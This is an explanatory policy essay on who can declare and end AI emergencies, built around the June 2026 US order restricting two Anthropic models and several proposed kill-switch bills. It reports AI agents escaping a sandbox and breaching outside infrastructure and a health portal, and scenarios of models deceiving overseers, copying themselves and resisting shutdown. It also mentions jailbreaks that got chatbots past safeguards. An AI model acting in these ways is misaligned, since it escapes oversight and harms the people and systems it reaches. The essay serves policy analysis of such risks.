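# Declaring and ending an AI emergency: who decides, on what evidence, and with what checks

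## What is an emergency declaration, and what would an AI emergency be?

An emergency declaration is a formal decision that an emergency exists, made by an official or body named in law. It gives the government powers it does not have in normal times. Legislators decide beforehand what those powers are, and many are mundane. For example, when President Truman declared a national emergency over Korea in 1950, federal agencies that normally had to advertise for competing bids could negotiate purchases directly. Emergency laws commonly set a trigger, the fact or finding required before anyone can declare an emergency. Many also set a sunset, a date on which the declaration lapses unless someone renews it.

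Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe emergency powers as authorities meant only for extraordinary circumstances, but say that many American ones have become "near-blank checks" for the executive (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

Calling something an emergency has no legal effect by itself. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the floor of the US Senate, and no law changed. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wanted Congress to pass a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September.

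### Constitutional emergencies, statutory declarations and orders to one company

A constitutional state of emergency changes how the constitution operates. Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that in many countries such an emergency lets the head of state suspend some or all constitutional rights. The United States differs at the federal level, because the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress.

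Thirty-five American state constitutions contain a "continuity of government" clause, which the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War so that states could keep functioning after an attack. Washington's clause, *Article 2, Section 42*, allows new laws to depart, during the emergency, from listed parts of the constitution, such as the rules on quorum and on who succeeds the governor. It covered only emergencies caused by enemy attack until voters added "catastrophic incidents" in November 2019. New York's clause, *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency*, is also broad and covers disasters, "natural or otherwise". An AI system that knocked out a power grid would fit either state's current wording fairly easily. Under a clause that names only enemy attack, someone would first have to argue that the system, or whoever was using it, counted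 as an enemy.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier discussed these clauses in the law review article *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024). State legislatures have rarely invoked them, so courts have hardly examined which events trigger them or what powers they grant. Frazier urged scholars and legislators to settle their meaning before a calamity.

A declaration under an ordinary statute leaves the constitution unchanged. The legislature has written the powers in advance, can amend them, and can attach conditions that a court may enforce. Most American emergency declarations are of this type, including those under the National Emergencies Act. *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*, an article in The Fulcrum by two staff members of the reform group Issue One, counted more than 50 national emergencies in force at once.

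An emergency order is narrower than a declaration. It is a binding instruction to a named company or about a named system, for example to suspend a model. It may rest on a declaration, but it need not. The Defense Production Act, a standing law, lets the president intervene in private production when national defense requires it, according to Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18*. The US government's restriction of two AI models in June 2026 also applied to particular products rather than to the whole country. An order is a smaller matter than a declaration for most citizens, but sunsets and renewal votes usually attach to declarations, so an order with some other legal basis can stay in force without being subject to either. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear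 limits.

### From detection to termination

An emergency has five steps, and somebody has to decide something different at each.

At detection, a company engineer or junior official often decides whether a piece of information is alarming enough to pass on, and to whom. At declaration, the named authority decides whether the facts meet the trigger. The next stage, measures, involves deciding which of the unlocked powers to use, against whom and for how long. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that if an AI system is running out of control, the US government should, within 48 hours, halt its further development, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and convene AI and national security experts.

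Renewal is the decision to extend an emergency when it reaches its sunset date. The decision depends on whether the danger persists and whether the powers are still needed, and a body other than the declarer often makes it. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them. Termination is the end of the emergency, which can come through lapse, a vote, a court ruling or the declarer's decision.

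*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery. It splits response into containment, which stops the incident, and threat neutralization, which removes its cause. A contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines, so a week without visible activity is weak evidence that the emergency is over. If officials relax containment before anyone has neutralized the threat, the situation returns to where it began.

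The steps can also happen out of order. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental ones, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. A circuit breaker would act before anyone declared an emergency, and the first human decision would be whether to leave the measure in place.

Legislators can attach checks to these steps. One is a supermajority escalator, under which each renewal needs a larger share of the legislature's votes than the last. Another is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a declaration or order was lawful. This check is weaker when courts show deference, meaning they accept the government's judgment on a question instead of deciding it themselves. A third is expert certification, a formal finding by independent specialists that the trigger has been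 met or is still met.

### Four kinds of AI emergency

The term "AI emergency" covers situations that have little in common except that they involve AI. Sanders, for instance, spoke of the possible loss of many millions of jobs. That harm would be serious but gradual, with no starting point at which an official could declare an emergency. Four other situations fit emergency law better.

In one kind of AI emergency, a system acts outside its operators' control. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists this among several containment failures that AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within weeks of each other. For the catastrophic version, Gruetzemacher adopts a definition in which nobody controls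 the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest picturing an unreleased frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. One can then ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what law would let it compel a shutdown.

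An AI emergency could come from people misusing a model on a large scale. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that publishes a model's weights with safeguards against questions about biological weapons. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and building a weapon then takes far less expertise. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that, in a recent test, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Nobody carried out the plans.

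A third possible emergency is the theft of a dangerous model. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, an American developer has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state, probably with an insider's help, copies the weights and resumes development without the safeguards. The thief avoids nearly all the cost of training, and the American government has few options, since nobody can "unrelease" weights.

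Finally, officials may judge a capability too dangerous before it has harmed anyone. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model makes AI research ten times faster, and tests suggest that it will soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the software that contains it. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a competitor might get there first. The case for an emergency order then rests wholly on a forecast. The scenario is less remote than it was in 2024. Kornbluh quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

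The table shows how these emergencies differ. Its entries are judgments based on the cases above, since there are too few real events to measure.

| Kind | Speed | Visibility | Natural end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| System outside its operators' control | Possibly faster than human decisions | The operator may see it first; a deceptive system may hide it | Removal of every copy, which is hard to prove |
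| Large-scale misuse | Months for safeguards to fail, then sudden | The attack is plain to see; the model's part in it may not be | A repair, if the developer still controls the model; none if the weights are public |
| Theft of a dangerous model | Quick to carry out, slow to show effects | Low, and often only after the fact | None, because copies persist |
| Capability judged too dangerous | Follows the developer's own schedule | Visible only to the company and its testers | A judgment that safeguards have caught up |

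The last column shows a problem for anyone drafting a law on AI emergencies. Unlike a flood, which recedes, a theft or an open release remains dangerous for as long as the copies exist, so a rule that the emergency lasts until the danger has passed could keep it going indefinitely. The drafter has to pick some other end point, such as when defenses are in place or when ordinary legislation takes over.

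### The two worries

The debate over these powers involves two fears. One is of a missed emergency, in which nobody with the power to act on a real danger does so in time. Wasil and colleagues described this fear early, in 2024, and found the US federal government weak in detection, escalation and response. An executive order then in force required companies to report the results of formal safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that an engineer noticed in some other way. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not see why faster AI research was a security matter. Senior officials had barely begun to think through such cases. Wasil and colleagues proposed remedies including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, drills and written triggers.

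This argument relied on invented scenarios, and the executive order is no longer in force, but later evidence mostly supports the argument. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the risks of underreporting. An OpenAI agent caused the breach, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. China has similar gaps. Its authorities now list AI incidents alongside natural disasters and epidemics as possible sources of catastrophe, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, judge preparedness underdeveloped.

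Mengesha and colleagues took a more systematic approach, listing 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rating 13 of them against a set of scenarios. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, with no substitutes, while existing institutions could handle more of a biological or cyber crisis. The team assigned the ratings itself, at most two per capability, and treats the numbers as tentative. I would not rely on the exact counts, but the finding that governments are least prepared for loss of control is plausible, since no agency has ever had to handle it.

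The other fear is of false alarms, meaning declarations or orders made when the danger is not real, and of what follows if they become a habit. In October 2026 Frazier, in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that growing concern about AI catastrophe threatens to normalize the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any actual emergency occurs. The American record gives this warning some support, since Braver and Somin describe "near-blank checks" and dozens of national emergencies have never been ended. Days later Frazier argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI "kill switches" leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

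Frazier has worried about both overreaction and inaction. An earlier opinion piece, *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, pointed to the poor American response to Covid-19 and called for AI companies to pay into an emergency fund. Another, *States need to define emergency*, argued that the same vague wording in state constitutions could let some legislators call a limited and unlikely threat an emergency and others refuse to act even after a major natural disaster. Wasil and colleagues also want triggers written down in advance, so the two camps partly agree. Agreeing on what the triggers should be is harder, and Mengesha and colleagues caution that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action.

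Wasil and colleagues' view conflicts with Frazier's when a dangerous capability has not yet harmed anyone. Wasil and colleagues hold that the best time to intervene is before AI research starts to run away, and so before the event that would prove the danger real. Frazier warns about officials who act at just that point. Many of these cases will remain unsettled even in hindsight, because if the government halts a model and no disaster follows, the order may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent.

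## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that evening. Commerce allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Nobody declared an emergency during these events. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

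### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which can find unknown flaws in software and write code to attack them. Anthropic let only selected organizations use Mythos, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Fable, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Both came out on 9 June. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

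The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk", a designation no American business had received before. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

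Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leader of the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

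Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic got, but both put it at less than a day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

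### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. That same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. He allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He kept the restrictions on Fable unchanged. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because Commerce could list exactly who would use it.

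On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on his letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. DW reported that Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

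Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of the company's own commitments. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly and commit staff and computing power to joint research. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests. Only the classifier dealt with the reported flaw, and the early-access commitment concerns future models rather than the two covered by the order.

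### How an export rule closed a product to Americans

Commerce controls exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. BIS usually publishes what it controls, but it can also inform a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters bind the company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not make them public. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

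Egan wrote before the letter to Anthropic became public, and inferred that Commerce was relying on its power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick had cited two other provisions. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. Egan's broader point, that the tool was familiar but nobody had used it on this scale, holds whichever provision applies.

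The order had such a wide effect partly because it used the phrase "foreign person". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter therefore covered a Canadian customer in Ohio and a French engineer at Anthropic's headquarters as well as users abroad. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only safe course was to block everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

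The weakest step in this reasoning is the claim that a person who types a question into a model and reads the reply has received an export. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Lutnick's order also applied to the whole world, although the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries.

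Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce's best argument is probably that access leaks the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chat session one.

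Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as help with building a cyberattack tool, might themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would support blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock has the stronger argument about ordinary users, though few would dispute that Commerce could control the model's weights.

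The government could also have used an emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners. A standing executive order had already declared a national emergency over threats to American information technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, this route is on even weaker legal ground than the export statute, in part because Congress barred the use of the Act against "informational materials" but put no such limit in the export statute. In that respect, the ordinary law gave officials more freedom than the emergency law would have.

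### Who decided, and on what evidence

The decision was legally Lutnick's, though the White House and the Treasury shaped it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. An application to export one shipment of equipment can therefore get more scrutiny within government than this order, which removed a product that Anthropic said had hundreds of millions of users.

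In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models but gave no supporting facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to its later, fuller account of the Amazon report, the researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

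Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could easily have checked it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

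The government defended itself mostly through David Sacks, an adviser to the president. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he says that a trusted partner had found a way to access the capabilities of a cyberweapon, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the administration was not worried about rival models because none reached the level of Mythos. That explains why it restricted only Anthropic, but does not address the finding that the jailbreak exposed nothing beyond what rival models could do. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the testing center.

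The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would explain some things that the jailbreak does not, such as why the order covered Mythos, which was never open to the public, and why Mythos came back through a list of approved users. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a false alarm. It is impossible to tell whether the fear about China was one too, because the government has published nothing to support it.

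Critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to export controls applied "selectively on a disfavored firm". Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe when he publicly celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

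### Objecting, ending and reviewing

Anthropic could object by telephone and apply for a license under the procedure in the letter, but there was no hearing before the order. Others who lost access had no say, including allied governments and security teams that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. CEPA argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued to have the order struck down as beyond the government's powers. The suit was still pending a week later when Commerce withdrew the order, which may leave the court with nothing to strike down.

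The letter set no date or condition for ending the restrictions, which were to last "until further notice". Sacks, an adviser, wrote in a post that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that it could lift the control, InfoQ (2026) reported, but his post was not binding. If a fix had to stop every jailbreak, the order could have lasted indefinitely. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that a permanent, foolproof fix never exists. Without an agreement between the two sides, only a court ruling, an act of Congress or a change of mind by Lutnick could have ended the restrictions.

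Bargaining ended the order, and Anthropic was well placed to bargain. It was valued at over $900 billion, and, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A small developer that received the same letter would have had much less to offer.

The main public review came at Kessler's July hearing on his bureau's budget. Democrats complained that enforcement was ad hoc and carried out through private letters. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinizing the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

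Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the process by pointing to how much officials had resolved in two weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the same quick reversal as a sign of volatile policy that confuses markets. Other developers nonetheless seem to have understood that the government expected cooperation. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

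In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed much the same thing, including a prior assessment by outside experts and protection against political favoritism.

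## What emergency powers over AI exist or have been proposed?

As of early December, Congress had not passed the kind of statutory process that Anthropic asked for, though members had drafted several versions since June 2026. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did. LawAI argued that improvising this way was a serious problem even if the June order was justified.

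Proposals for a dedicated AI emergency power came before the June order. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy that would give the administration emergency powers against imminent AI threats.

### Laws that American officials could use now

The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act gives the president power over dealings with foreigners, which would be useful if a foreign state were buying access to a model or had stolen its weights. It fits badly if an American company's model escapes control in an American data center with no foreigner involved. That is close to the kind of crisis that Mengesha and colleagues found governments least prepared for. The declaration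 lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

The Defense Production Act lets the president, without declaring an emergency, make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry, and the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests. Officials might argue that the Act also lets them allocate computing power away from a dangerous training run, but Congress designed the law to increase production, not stop it, and no court has tested the argument. The main powers expire unless Congress periodically reauthorizes them, but the Act sets no general time limit on individual orders.

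Senator Sanders's speech of 2 December added nothing to these powers, because only a president can declare a national emergency and the Senate cannot make law alone. Even a presidential declaration would not by itself have restricted AI companies. A president who declares an emergency must name the statutes whose powers the declaration makes available. Congress has written no emergency statute for AI models, so the president would have had to find an existing statute that applied to the companies.

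### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the co-sponsor. Lieu's website carries a draft dated 13 July. The introduced bill has the same official purpose as the draft, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described the same maximum fines and the same department that would give the orders, but smaller clauses may have changed.

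Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Roughly, this means a model has resisted shutdown, hidden its actions, escaped control or caused very large unintended harm. The secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's computer security arm, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement.

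The secretary could not act on a forecast, because the incident must already have occurred. If a developer's tests suggested that its next model would soon be able to deceive its overseers, the secretary would have to wait until the model did so outside a test. The bill probably could not have authorized the June order either, since a jailbreak that researchers find and report is not a covered incident.

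The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary can make the company stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The list is open-ended, so the secretary could presumably also order something milder, such as disabling one capability. The draft mentions milder steps, such as slowing a model down or switching to an earlier version, only as things to consider when the department writes rules on the shutdown tools that companies must maintain. The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure is also mentioned there and not in the emergency clause, so protection for a power company that relied on the model would depend on the secretary counting that risk as part of proportionality.

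A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has behaved), tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other means. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the measures and the company, but the draft sets no deadline.

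A company that receives an order has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to reply. If no reply comes, the petition counts as denied, so the department can turn a company down without giving a reason. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no standard for reviewing the order.

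A company that violates the emergency provisions risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for violating the bill's other rules is $2 million a day. The emergency maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying the order. The secretary could then refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

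The bill would not cover smaller developers. It would apply to a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales would be exempt, although the department could revise these definitions by rule.

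The draft sets no maximum duration for an order and no conditions for lifting one, and it never requires a vote by Congress. A company can ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, so one that repairs the fault in the third week would have no set procedure for getting the order lifted, and the order would not expire on its own. The company could still go to court, but the judges would mainly consider whether the secretary had acted lawfully in issuing the order. The secretary could lift the order voluntarily and would face pressure to do so if millions of people missed the product, but a company with few customers or little political influence might wait a long time.

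Supporters have said more about the duty to maintain a shutdown capability than about the emergency power to issue orders. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", Roll Call reported. Rep. Lieu's office argued in a release that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will ship faster and win customers. That argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a bill without the emergency power.

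### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, another 2026 bill in the U.S. House, includes most of what Lieu's draft omits. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of it in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk can be impending, so the secretary could act on a forecast.

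The power has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts for up to 45 days. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can skip this step but must put that judgment in writing. The company has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and give the company all the information behind it. Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence.

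A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days but does not vote on renewals.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must rescind the order once the company meets those conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a company's application for rescission within 14 days.

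The bill allows less room for court review. Judges cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. If a secretary issued a provisional order and withdrew it after 18 days in return for commitments, as Lutnick did with the June order, no court would consider whether the facts justified it. Companies can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case.

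The emergency section of Obernolte's bill would also be the only means by which any federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. An order issued on those grounds under another law would be unenforceable. However, the rule depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary who gave the same reason could argue that the rule did not apply.

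The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, or $5 million in Lieu's bill. Anyone who willfully violates an order can also go to prison for up to ten years, which probably deters executives more than the fine does.

### The Senate drafts, the SAFE AI outline and California

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on talks involving Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks aimed to let the government block the release of certain models it considers unsafe, and to let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were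 debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

In mid-September, how much power the government would have was still under discussion. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), no bill text was public yet, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. In October she released her own framework, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

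The reported terms do not specify who would judge a model unsafe, how long a block would last, what would end it, or whether the government could stop a model already in use. Without that last power, the bill would do nothing about a model found to be dangerous after release. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks were at a standstill by the end of September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

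Representatives Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat), Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promised due process, but they did not say in the announcement who would hold the authority, who would judge the danger, how long an order would last or how a company could contest it. They were still taking advice on the bill's wording and could still settle these points.

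California may move sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The state could also cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors, a standing limit that might reduce the need for emergency orders.

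Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explained that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would get the first chance to act. This seems sensible for most faults, since the developer understands the system best, but arguing over who should respond could take hours in a fast-moving incident. The power would also not cover a company that did not know what its model was doing, since that company could not have refused to act. The recommendations would help by cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, while Lieu's draft gives companies 15 days.

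Neither Newsom's announcement nor the news report specified which official would give the order, how long it could last, whether it could be appealed, or what test would have to be met before the system could run again. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

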